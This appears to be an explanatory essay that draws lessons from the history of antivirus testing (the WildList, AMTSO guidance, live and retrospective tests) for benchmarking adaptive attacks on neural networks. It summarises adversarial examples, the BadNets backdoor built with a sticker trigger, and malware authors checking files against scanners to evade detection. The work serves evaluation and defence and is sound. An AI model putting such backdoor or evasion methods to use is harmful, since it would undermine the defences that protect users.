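# Lessons from antivirus testing for benchmarking adaptive attacks on neural networks

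## What it means to test a defence against an attacker who adapts

Antivirus testing measures how well security software recognises malicious programs (malware) and how rarely it interferes with harmless ones. Testers have published such results for more than thirty years, while malware writers have kept altering their programs to evade detection and vendors have learned to tune their products to the tests. Researchers who defend neural networks face a similar measurement problem. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following hand-written rules for each case. An attacker can cause errors by slightly altering an input, or tamper with the training so that the network misbehaves when a chosen signal is present.

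In both fields, people judge a defence by its score on a benchmark, a fixed procedure that makes results comparable. Attackers don't have to follow that procedure, and when they don't, a good score may no longer show that the defence works.

### How a malware detector reaches a verdict

The oldest antivirus method is the signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies a malicious file. Analysts extract the pattern and add it to a database, and the product compares every file on the user's machine against that database. Signatures work well on malware the company has already seen. Malware authors responded with polymorphic code, which encrypts or rewrites parts of itself so that each copy looks different. Vendors then added heuristics, looser rules that flag suspicious features, such as a malformed file header, in files nobody has analysed yet.

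Other layers rely on more than the contents of the file. Behavioural detection monitors what a program does when it runs, on the user's machine or inside an isolated virtual one. Cloud reputation services let the product look up what the vendor's servers hold about a file. Vendors also train classifiers on large collections of malicious and harmless files to pick up statistical differences between the two groups.

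A tester has to decide which of these layers to switch on, and the choice can change the result substantially. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Tests*, a series from an independent testing laboratory, run any sample (here, a single file) that the scanner misses on a machine with internet access, so that the behavioural layer is tested too. A contributor to the forum thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) gave the results for one product, Panda, which detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online, and protected the machine in 99.17% of cases once the samples ran. These figures are second-hand, but the pattern is plausible. A test of the offline scanner alone would have measured Panda in a configuration that hardly anyone uses.

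The detection rate is the share of malicious samples a detector stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples it wrongly treats as malicious. Neither means much alone, since a product that blocked every file would have a perfect detection rate. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. If a computer holds 200,000 files and two are malicious, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will raise about 200 false alarms.

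AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test September 2025* (2025) tested 19 products against roughly ten thousand malicious samples and also checked for false positives. The laboratory checks both because, as its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains, a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor who accepts lax detection rules. In that report's March 2026 test, the counts ranged from 2 false alarms for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, which makes Panda's 99.17% less impressive. The laboratory tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers a product's score. It treats the counts as relative because nobody has a complete collection of the world's harmless software. According to AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), false positives can also rise when a product is offline and cannot consult the vendor's list of known harmless files.

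### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual definition for images, given by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an altered version x′ of an image x with true label y is an adversarial example if the distance between x and x′ is small and the classifier assigns x′ a label other than y.

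"Small" needs a number, and researchers normally supply one with a norm, a mathematical measure of the size of the change. The most common is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. This lets the attacker change every value in the image, each by at most eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is instead the square root of the sum of squared changes, so limiting it allows large changes to a few values or small changes to all of them.

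Real attackers do not observe such limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They still consider the limits useful, because a limit makes robustness a well-defined quantity and because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands small changes may still fail under realistic ones. The limits also suit malware poorly, since an attacker may rewrite as much of a file as he likes provided the program still does its damage.

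A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one into a classifier of American road signs. They pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto signs in the training images, changed the labels on the altered stop signs to "speed limit", and trained the network on the result. The backdoored network scored 89.3% on average on ordinary images, against 90.0% for a clean one. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

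A buyer who checks such a model on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong, because none of them contain the trigger. Retraining may not remove the problem either. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and adapted it to Swedish ones, its accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on images with the trigger. The accuracy of a network without a backdoor, adapted the same way, fell from 72.7% to 70.2%.

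The two attacks pose different problems for a tester. An adversarial example exploits mistakes that an honestly trained network already makes, and the norm limit defines the region to search for them. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger in secret, and it can be almost anything. In the same researchers' experiments on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of an image was enough.

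### Threat models and the scores that depend on them

A claim that a model is "robust" is incomplete without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one a defence is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no restrictions could replace the whole picture. The threat model also limits which attacks count as refutations. If researchers claim a defence withstands changes up to a certain ℓ2 size, a successful attack of some other kind is useful research but does not refute the claim.

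The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the whole system. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the network's design but not its trained parameters.

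Once the threat model is fixed, two scores follow. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, such as a stop sign with a sticker read as a speed limit. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried on each. If testers count attack success only on inputs the model got right to begin with, a simple relation links the two:

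robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Croce and Hein (2020) retested one well-known defended model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Its accuracy was 87.14% on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) and 44.04% under attack (robust accuracy), so the attacks succeeded on about half of the images it had classified correctly.

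Clean accuracy, like the false-positive count in an antivirus test, shows when a defence gains security by performing worse on ordinary inputs. For defences that refuse to classify suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that shows how many clean inputs the defence rejects as its threshold tightens.

### Static and adaptive evaluation

In a static evaluation, the tester uses a set of attacks fixed before the defence was known. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker first learns exactly how the defence works and then designs an attack against it.

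The case for the second rests on Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and rivals take products apart, so a defence that depends on secrecy may fail everywhere at once when somebody learns how it works.

The rule still permits secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace a secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify. A single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An antivirus signature database meets the first condition, since vendors replace signatures constantly, but does poorly on the second. Anyone can install the product and keep modifying a file until it passes,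 and so learn what they need to evade detection.

A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence to find out how badly it can fail. One can fairly object that this is too much to grant, since many real attackers know little about their target and NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical. But a defence that survives a thorough attack by someone with full knowledge should also survive one by someone with less. Surviving a poorly informed attacker doesn't show that a defence would withstand a better-informed one.

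Static tests also fail because researchers tuned every existing attack against the defences of the time, so a new defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness it exploits. Many attacks on neural networks, including the standard one, projected gradient descent, follow the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the input affects the error. A defence can make those gradients useless while the same harmful inputs still fool the model. The old attack then fails to find them, but an attacker who knows about the trick finds them another way. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of "very limited utility" as evidence.

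Random testing is no substitute for an adaptive attack. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, but its designer has to show that no attack works. No finite test can show that. An adaptive evaluation is therefore only as good as the effort and skill that went into it, and is harder to standardise than a fixed list of samples.

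### Scoring by the worst case for each input

Even after a tester has chosen the attacks, the method of counting matters. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and the tester runs three attacks, each of which fools it on a different three images.

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Survives all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | fooled | correct | correct | no |
| 4–6 | correct | fooled | correct | no |
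| 7–9 | correct | correct | fooled | no |
| 10 | correct | correct | correct | yes |

Each attack alone leaves seven of the ten images correctly classified, so a tester who reports the best single attack will publish a robust accuracy of 70%. A real attacker can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works. The model then classifies only image 10 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 10%.

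In general, let A be the set of attacks and x₁ to xₙ the inputs. Let s(x, a) equal 1 if the model still classifies x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The two scores are:

Best single attack: min over a in A of [ (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ, a) ]

Worst case for each input: (1/n) Σᵢ [ min over a in A of s(xᵢ, a) ]

The formulas differ only in whether the minimum comes before or after the average. The second score cannot exceed the first, because an input counts towards it only if every attack fails on that input. The gap between the scores depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same inputs. If all three attacks had succeeded on the same three images, both scores would be 70%.

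Croce and Hein score a model by the worst case on each input across four different kinds of attack. In their results, this score is usually only slightly lower than the score under the best single attack, and Carlini and colleagues also observe that the two tend to be close in practice. One well-known model had 44.28% robust accuracy under the best single attack and 44.04% in the worst case. The gap was larger for some models, with one falling from 29.10% to 26.93% and another from 20.44% to 18.50%.

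The choice of attacks lowered these models' measured robustness far more than the method of counting did. One of the four attacks fooled the last model on no additional images, leaving it at its clean accuracy of 79.28%. The model's designers had reported 52.4% under attack. A tester who ran only the failed attack would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly robust.

Per-input scoring also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which defence X does better against one attack and defence Y against another. It cannot account for attacks outside the set. True robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every change the threat model permits. Checking every change usually takes too much computation, so any measured figure is an upper limit. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang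 (2022) ran a different set of attacks on 45 leading defences. For 29 of them, it gave a stricter result than the best evaluation then known.

Occasionally, a mathematical proof sets a minimum for a classifier's accuracy under attack. For one classifier of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy, compared with a proven minimum of 93.32%, which leaves little room for a better attack. Such proofs cover only the inputs examined and the stated limit on changes to them, and they remain impractical for most large networks.

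### The problem both fields share

An antivirus detection rate is an average over files already collected. A product that stops 99.9% of ten thousand samples misses ten. The 99.9% would be a fair forecast if the next attacker picked a file at random from the same population, but malware authors commonly check new files against the major products and release the ones that pass. The ten misses are therefore a better guide to the next attack than the 9,990 successes. The same doubt applies to any fixed collection, including the WildList, a monthly list of viruses confirmed to be spreading that long served as the standard test set.

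Robustness tests on neural networks search for the worst input within a limit chosen for mathematical convenience, often without evidence that anyone would attack that way. Malware tests, by contrast, can draw on files that criminals have used.

According to NIST, the value of a machine learning defence depends on how well it withstands unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, but the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers routinely cannot be compared. NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, though it acknowledges that this is difficult and slow. Standardising the attacks would make scores comparable and easy to produce, but every designer would then know in advance which attacks to prepare for. A benchmark score is evidence about security only to the extent that the test resembles what an attacker would do after seeing the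 defence.

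## The WildList and the stale test set, 1993–2007

In the early 1990s, most testers compared antivirus products by running them over a collection of infected files and counting how many each caught. Researchers called such a collection a zoo, because most of the viruses in it had never spread outside a laboratory. Researchers knew of over 10,000 viruses by about 1997, when Gordon wrote *What is Wild?*, and most had little chance of infecting anyone. A high zoo score couldn't show how a product handled the few viruses its users were likely to meet.

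Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList in 1993 to find out which viruses were spreading. Virus Bulletin, a magazine that reviews antivirus products, already kept a test set of viruses that it believed to be spreading. Wells extended the idea by collecting reports from a network of contributors around the world.

The issue for February 1995, which survives as Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995), names 16 reporters, from Iceland to South Africa. They could report a virus only after receiving a sample and identifying it, and Wells left out rumours. The main part of the list was for viruses that at least two reporters had seen. It contained 106, including Michelangelo, which all 16 had seen. A second part listed another 91 that only one reporter had seen, as possible regional outbreaks.

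The two-reporter rule kept out one-off reports. It also made it harder for a vendor to add an obscure virus that only its own product could detect. Bontchev acknowledged this second benefit in his otherwise critical 1999 paper, *The WildList—Still Useful?* Because testers could all work from one public list, their results became easier to repeat and compare.

### How certifiers used the list

Wells (1997) warned readers not to treat *The WildList* as a list of the most common viruses, because it recorded which viruses were spreading but not how many machines they had reached. By then, Virus Bulletin and the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), an American company that certified antivirus products, were both basing their tests on it.

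To earn NCSA's certificate, a scanner had to detect every virus in the main part of the list. NCSA used a two-month-old list to give vendors time to add detection. Checkmark, a certification scheme run by the magazine *Secure Computing*, used a three-month-old list. Neither scheme required scanners to detect every virus in the second part, although those viruses were infecting people's computers too.

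Testers working from the same list could still run different tests. Each copy of a polymorphic virus looks different, so a tester needs many copies to find out whether a product detects it reliably. When Gordon visited NCSA's laboratory, technicians there had replicated only six of the polymorphic viruses. Checkmark's testers had made a thousand copies of each one they had replicated so far. Different variants could also share a name. Bontchev worked for FRISK, an Icelandic vendor whose product once failed a Virus Bulletin test on a virus called One_Half. He found that the magazine had used a different variant from the one on the list.

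Virus Bulletin had its own certificate, the VB100. Under the rules in its *VB100 Procedures*, a later document, the laboratory tested each product at three points during the review. It denied the certificate to any product that missed even one WildList sample at any of those points, or that produced even one false positive on a set of clean files.

### What the list left out by 2007

*The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007), from the German testing laboratory AV-Test, is the most detailed examination of the list. It compiles figures for every issue from October 1995 to May 2007.

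The WildList included only malware that copies itself, meaning viruses, worms and some bots, and only for MS-DOS and Windows. By 2007 criminals had largely moved to Trojan horses, which do not copy themselves and which attackers distribute by email or through websites. These are unrelated to the trojans planted in neural networks. According to the vendor Panda, Trojan horses made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007, and worms 8%. Of the ten threats that Microsoft's desktop products blocked most often, only one was eligible for the WildList. A product could therefore detect everything on the list and still miss most of the malware its users encountered.

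The list also grew slowly, by an average of about 13 entries a month over more than eleven years. AV-Test's intake of new malicious files rose from around 10,000 a month at the end of 2004 to 100,000 at the end of 2006 and 225,000 by mid-2007. At the mid-2007 rate, 13 entries a month is one for every 17,000 new files (0.006%). This comparison is a little unfair because it sets a long-run average against a single recent month. In May 2007 the list gained 35 entries, or one for every 6,400 new files (0.016%).

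AV-Test counted files and the WildList normally counted variants, so neither percentage is the share of new malware that the list covered. Two files that differed by a single byte counted as two in AV-Test's figures. A variant is one particular version of a virus, and a polymorphic virus can produce thousands of different files and still take up one WildList entry. A malware family groups related variants, and the Mytob worm had so many that its entries carried numbers as high as 498. Counts of infected machines differ from all of these. On 44,182 computers, the vendor Trend Micro had found 561,626 malicious files that used one Windows flaw.

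Most of the 225,000 files were also ineligible. If 8% of them were worms, as Panda's figures suggest, about 18,000 could have qualified, and the 35 additions in May come to 0.2% of those. This rough estimate makes the gap much smaller than the raw figures do. Marx and Dessmann expected between 100 and 1,000 new entries a month, given the growth in files. Instead, monthly additions fell from an average of 36 in 2005 to 20 in early 2007. Marx and Dessmann conceded that this decline was partly accurate, since self-replicating malware was becoming less important.

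### How old a sample was when a product met it

By 2007 the WildList for a given month usually appeared about 40 days after that month ended. Many testers waited longer and used a list three months old, so that vendors had time to add detection for any listed viruses they missed. The table gives timelines for two viruses that reporters first saw in May 2007, one at the start of the month and one at the end.

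| Stage | Date | Age if first seen on 1 May | Age if first seen on 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting period ends | 31 May | 30 days | 0 days |
| List appears | 10 July | 70 days | 40 days |
| Tester uses the list three months later | 10 October | 162 days | 132 days |

So a new entry was between four and a half and five and a half months old when such a test used it. If the tester counted the three months from the end of May instead of from publication, the range would be 92 to 122 days. Vendors were by then updating their products every few hours. Either way, those with access to the shared samples had months to prepare for a test whose contents they knew.

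The delay had grown over the years. The list for May 2000 came out nine days before the month ended and already included the LoveLetter worm, which 21 reporters had seen. The system worked quickly for outbreaks of that size. In the first five months of 2007, no new entry had more than four reporters. By then, attackers were sending malware in smaller, often regional campaigns, and a virus that infected thousands of people in one country might never get a second reporter.

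Marx and Dessmann blamed testers for the extra three months, since nothing about the list required the delay. They also proposed using the list more strictly, by testing each product as it stood at the end of the reporting period, before the vendor could see the list. This form of retrospective test would show whether users had protection while the malware was spreading, rather than several months later, as the usual test did.

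### Who reported, and what they had reason to leave out

The May 2007 issue named 84 reporters, of whom 11 reported anything. In October 1995, nine of the 33 reporters had been active, so the number of active reporters had barely grown while the list had more than doubled. Reporters were volunteers who had to wait for a form and return it promptly. Only named individuals could take part, so no colleague could fill in for a reporter who was ill or on holiday.

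Bontchev had already shown that many infections went unreported, because users tended to contact a vendor only when its product failed to deal with a virus. Alan Solomon, who ran a British antivirus company, had demonstrated this with Cascade, a virus that seemed to be extinct. When he released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, his company received many reports. Cascade had been spreading all along, but antivirus products had been removing it without trouble. A list built from such reports over-represents the viruses that products handle badly, which makes it a harder test in one respect but a less accurate record of which viruses are spreading.

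Bontchev could estimate the gap between infections and reports for one virus, Groov, which spread through Word documents and tried to upload a file to FRISK's server each time it copied itself. He inferred from the uploads that Groov had infected tens of thousands of machines, but FRISK received only two reports with the sample the WildList required.

Vendors also had a reason not to report viruses their own products missed, because those viruses could soon turn up in a certification test. Only 10–15% of the listed reporters appeared to work outside the antivirus industry, so few people could fill any gaps this left. Marx and Dessmann suggested that vendors might be leaving out troublesome samples, but called this "pure speculation".

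The ColdApe virus emailed the editor of *Virus Bulletin* whenever it spread, and after about 15 weeks Bontchev knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many belonged to customers of two large vendors, Network Associates and Symantec. Yet, according to the WildList's organisers, none of the other reporters had submitted the virus. Bontchev concluded from this case that some vendors avoid reporting viruses that their current product can't detect. However, bad administration could also explain the missing reports. The organisers had discarded several of Bontchev's own reports because they believed he had sent no samples, but he had sent them to Wells.

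The list's owner also had a conflict of interest. By 2007 the WildList belonged to Cybertrust, the parent company of ICSA Labs, which sold certifications based partly on the list. Marx and Dessmann argued that an easier list would let more products pass and so bring in more money. They inferred this from "basic economics" and gave no evidence that anyone had kept the list easy on purpose. But a certifier also needs buyers to trust its certificate, which is a reason not to make the test too easy.

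The two conflicts of interest could reinforce each other, because vendors supplied most of the samples and paid for tests that used them, and the company that owned the WildList profited when products passed. Marx and Dessmann therefore wanted the list to have an independent owner, preferably an organisation of antivirus users, and more reporters from outside the industry.

### The case for keeping it

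Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, accepted many of these criticisms but still thought the list mattered more than ever. She agreed that it excluded most kinds of malware, that the two-reporter rule could hide local outbreaks, and that reporters might favour threats their competitors missed.

She argued first that a clear standard had improved detection across the industry. Vendors knew exactly what they had to detect, and they had to share samples to do well. The three main certifiers of the time, Virus Bulletin, ICSA Labs and Checkmark, all used the list in some way, which had given it credibility with the public.

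The second was about fraud. Criminals had begun to sell fake antivirus programs, which claimed to find infections that didn't exist and charged for removing them, or installed malware themselves. Ordinary users could not tell these from real products on their own, but a widely recognised certificate helped. Landesman feared that without the WildList there would be no unbiased certification left. She thought better technology, more money and better management could fix the list's faults, but that public trust would be hard to rebuild.

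The argument about fraud is good, and stale samples barely weaken it, because a fake scanner will fail a test on five-month-old viruses as surely as a test on new ones. But the argument supports having some credible test that frauds cannot pass, which need not be the WildList. Several testing organisations already made little or no use of it.

Landesman wrote two months after researchers and testers met in Reykjavik for the first International Antivirus Testing Workshop. Abrams (2007), in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing*, described "virtually unanimous" agreement there that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects users. Abrams worked for the vendor Eset, and ICSA Labs, which owned the list, sent nobody to the workshop. Abrams also credited the list with making tests repeatable.

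At the workshop, Myles Jordan of Microsoft said the industry clung to WildList tests because they were easy to pass. John Hawes, who worked for Virus Bulletin, asked why, if so, some products failed in every review. The AV-Comparatives blog post *The “undead” WildList* offered several answers. Products could fail on false positives alone, the list still contained boot-sector viruses from ten years earlier, and some vendors had no access to the official sample collection. Testers' mistakes and temporary software bugs could also be to blame.

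A test can also be hard to pass without a single error even when each sample is easy to detect. If a product has a probability p of missing any one entry, and its misses are independent, its chance of detecting all n entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 entries, about the length of the list in 1999, a product that misses one entry in a thousand has a 74% chance of a perfect score, so it will fail about one test in four. Real misses are not independent, which changes the exact figure but not the general point.

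In *Call of the WildList*, Harley and Lee considered what the tests were still good for in 2010. They listed the familiar objections, including the long delay and participating vendors' advance access to the samples. They then asked whether the test still separated good products from bad ones, and what would happen to the checking of samples if testers abandoned it. Harley (2010) had argued in a blog post that February that the test still separated products, because mainstream ones that should have passed sometimes failed. He added that nobody abandons a recognised certificate for being too easy, and that some vendors had withdrawn from Virus Bulletin's tests because they couldn't pass consistently.

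Harley also valued the list because somebody had checked its samples. Many testers had switched to live malware, as AMTSO, the industry's testing standards body, recommended, and had often stopped verifying that every file was malicious. Products can then lose marks for correctly ignoring harmless or broken files. But the WildList's organisers checked samples by hand, which took time. Marx and Dessmann wanted to automate most of the work and publish within two or three days of the month's end, even if an occasional wrong file got through. That seems reasonable for a test of current protection, provided vendors can dispute the errors, but less so for an all-or-nothing certificate, since one bad file could fail every product that correctly ignored it.

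### A minimum bar and a measure of protection

Bontchev had proposed keeping the list but using it only to rule products out. A product that fails to detect the viruses on the list is not worth considering, and the buyer needs further tests to find out whether one that detects them all is any good.

A hypothetical example shows why failing the test is more informative than passing it. Suppose half of all products protect their users well, and 95% of these good products pass. Suppose 80% of the poor products also pass, because their vendors have had the samples for months. Then only 20% of the products that fail are good, compared with 54% of those that pass, which is hardly more than the 50% a buyer would have assumed without any test. As the test gets easier for poor products, a buyer learns less from a pass.

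For neural networks too, a standard attack suite can rule out bad defences more easily than it can identify good ones. This limits how much we should trust a ranking such as RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers.

A minimum bar is a poor way to rank the products that clear it. Bontchev noted that most products in Virus Bulletin's reviews scored close to 100% on the WildList, so readers could not tell which was best. One major vendor had announced that it would concentrate on the two or three hundred listed viruses and treat the rest, more than 40,000 at the time, as secondary. Bontchev thought this was a mistake, because anyone could download the unlisted viruses from virus-exchange websites. An obscure Russian virus infected 3,500 workstations at one of FRISK's customers after somebody downloaded it to test antivirus products.

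Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, distinguished certification tests, which check that a product reaches an acceptable standard, from comparative tests, which try to find the best one. He thought shared, verified samples still had some use in certification but were hard to defend in comparisons, because products will not differ much on malware that most vendors already know. The Australian laboratory Enex TestLab (2011) suggested using the WildList for regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Old samples suit this purpose because a product that detected a virus last year should still detect it now.

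Virus Bulletin kept the WildList in its certification for years after the Reykjavik workshop, but eventually replaced it with frequently renewed sets of 1,000–2,000 recent samples. It also stopped requiring perfect detection. Under version 1.4 of its *VB100 Methodology*, a product can pass with 75% detection, and a grade shows how far above that it scored. The stated aim is to establish whether the product's static detection layer can recognise common, file-based Windows threats without too many false alarms. Certification therefore doesn't show how well the product's other layers work, or whether it can detect malware that an attacker has altered to evade it.

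## Live tests and the dispute over writing new malware, 2006–2026

The Reykjavik workshop in May 2007 also led the industry to start writing rules for better tests. In early 2008, vendors and testers met in Bilbao, Spain, to settle the charter of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). According to Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008), they worried about a growing mismatch between what security products did and how reviewers tested them. Products now watched programs run, but many tests still only had them scan files.

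AMTSO published its first guidance that autumn, a guide to testing with live malware and a list of nine principles. eWeek noted at the time that following the guidance was voluntary. AMTSO added a tenth principle in 2018. Under *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), testers must not endanger the public and must treat products equally. They must also take care to classify samples correctly and use enough of them for the results to be statistically valid.

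### How a whole-product test runs

A whole-product test exposes an installed product, with all its layers switched on, to live threats. The most careful version handles one threat at a time:

1. Find a threat that is spreading now, such as a web page that installs malware.
2. Run it on an unprotected machine to confirm that it works.
3. Install the product on an identical machine, let it update, and expose it to the threat.
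4. Check what the malware managed to do to the machine.
5. Restore the machine to its original state and start again with the next threat.

Choices at each step can change the result. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), a reissue of the 2008 guide, recommends real computers over virtual ones because some malware behaves differently when it detects a virtual machine. The malware should also arrive as it would in a real infection, because a product may block a file during download but miss the same file if the tester copies it onto the disk. Many products ask the user what to do, so the tester needs a fixed rule for answering. If the tester always says no, a product that asks permission to block a threat will appear ineffective.

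Recording the outcome reliably is hard. AMTSO's *Whole-Product Testing Guidelines* (2016), first adopted in 2010, advise testers not to rely on the product's own logs, which can be incomplete or wrong. Testers can instead monitor the machine themselves or compare its state before and after the attack. They also have to define success in advance, because a product may clean the machine of a password stealer only after the malware has sent the user's passwords to a criminal.

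Scanning a folder of files leaves most of a product's layers of protection untested. It cannot show whether the product would have blocked the malicious web page or stopped the program once it began doing harm. A tester could examine each layer separately and combine the results, but AMTSO recommends against this because layers often work together to stop a threat.

### What live testing costs

Live tests are hard to repeat. The product updates, the malware's servers go offline, and a malicious site may serve different code, or none, on a second visit. The test itself may also expose a rare threat to a vendor's cloud service, so a product tested an hour later could have an advantage. Testers can't run the same test again, but they can keep detailed logs to prove what happened and continue testing over weeks with new threats.

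Live tests are also slow, so they use fewer samples. Suppose a product would stop 97% of all current threats and a tester picks M of them at random. The standard deviation of the measured rate is about:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / M)

For a product that detects 97% of malware, the standard error of the measured detection rate is 0.17 percentage points with 10,000 random samples and 0.85 points with 400. *AV Testing Exposed*, a paper by Košinár, Malcho and colleagues from the vendor ESET, simulated this sampling error by repeatedly drawing 1,000 files from a collection of a million. A product that detected exactly 97% of the full collection scored between 95.3% and 98.6% on these samples.

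Giving every product the same threats helps, because two products' scores can then differ only through threats that one stops and the other misses. But there may be few such threats. If product A alone stops eight and product B alone stops four, the evidence that A is better is weak, because two equally good products would split twelve such threats at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

Košinár and colleagues also questioned whether testers were averaging the right thing. They proposed working out the share of attacks that a product stops for each user, then averaging over users:

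protection = (1/n) Σᵤ (attacks on user u that the product stops / attacks on user u)

If a product stops six of eight attacks on one user and neither of two attacks on another, it has stopped 60% of attacks, but the average protection per user is 37.5%. Testers rarely have the data for such calculations. Most count each file once, however many people it reached, so in a set of 10,000 files a product would lose 0.01 percentage points for missing a worm that infected computers worldwide.

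### Retrospective tests

A retrospective test measures how well a product handles malware its vendor has never seen. In ESET's example, the tester stops updating a scanner on 30 April, collects malware that appears between 1 May and 31 July, and runs the old scanner on it. Igor Muttik of McAfee described the method in 2001, and AV-Comparatives and AV-Test adopted it.

The method uses real malware and guarantees that the vendor had no signature for it. It also captures some adaptation by attackers, who check new files against scanners before release, as Lau described in *Race to zero with online scanners*. This checking may put popular products at a disadvantage, since attackers have little reason to test new malware against a product that few people use.

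However, freezing a product removes some of its protection, because users would have received many updates during those three months. Cloud reputation services are a bigger problem, because a tester can't freeze the vendor's servers. The old product either connects to them and benefits from what the vendor has learned since April, or it can't connect and loses a layer of protection it would have had in April. AMTSO's members were already raising this objection in 2009. The problem makes retrospective results hard to interpret for any product that depends heavily on the cloud.

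### Checking that samples work

A malware sample is active if it does something malicious in the test environment. Inactive samples include corrupted files and malware that needs a server which no longer exists. A product should not lose marks for ignoring them.

AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) describes two ways to confirm that a sample is active. The tester can run the sample while monitoring tools record its behaviour, or run it, switch the machine off and examine the disk for changes. Monitoring gives more detail, but some malware detects common tools and behaves differently. Testers must also interpret the results, because many malware authors compress or disguise their executable files with a program called a packer, and packers can behave suspiciously themselves. When testers can't run every sample, AMTSO asks them at least to check that the operating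 system can load each one.

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) rejects the shortcut of skipping all this and accepting any file that several antivirus products detect. A signature can match a broken copy as easily as a working one, and vendors sometimes copy each other's mistakes. The shortcut is also circular, because it uses products' verdicts to choose the samples on which those products will be tested.

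VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through many vendors' scanners, has the same weaknesses. It also doesn't test products as people use them. According to AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*, VirusTotal usually relies on static command-line scanners, often without a connection to the vendor's cloud, so it may miss files that the full product would stop.

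Checking samples takes time, and fresh ones go stale quickly. A malicious web address can be dead within a day. AMTSO therefore allows testers to run the products first, validate the samples afterwards and count only the valid ones.

Vendors can then dispute the samples they missed. In one AV-Comparatives test with about 38,000 samples, vendors disputed 38. The laboratory accepted 25 of these disputes, fewer than one per thousand samples tested, and no awards changed. None of the disputed files was corrupted or clearly harmless. But 25 is a minimum for the number of errors, because only nine of the 21 vendors gave feedback and a vendor has no reason to dispute a bad sample that its product detected. AV-Comparatives had also removed some samples before anyone complained.

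Košinár and colleagues were less satisfied with disputes as a safeguard. They wrote that unsuitable files often made up more than 10% of test sets, and that testers were leaving vendors to find them. A vendor had to prove that each missed file was invalid or lose the mark. As a vendor, ESET had an obvious interest in making this complaint, but it is reasonable when applied to testers who did little checking of their own.

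### Consumer Reports and its 5,500 variants

Even a fresh malware sample may already have reached some vendors, so testers can be certain that nobody has seen a sample only if they make it themselves. In August 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports announced that it had done this. It had hired a consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, to help test 12 products. Information Security News reported that they created 5,500 new variants from six categories of known viruses to see how the products handled threats not in their signature databases.

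The antivirus industry reacted angrily. Muttik, quoted in InternetNews' *AV Vendors Flip Over CU’s ‘Dummy Viruses’*, warned that viruses made for testing can leak and cause real trouble. Hawes thought the exercise pointless because criminals were already writing plenty of new viruses. In *Respecting the testing*, Hawes (2006) went further, writing that creating viruses was never justified and that the magazine had damaged its credibility as surely as if it had committed a crime.

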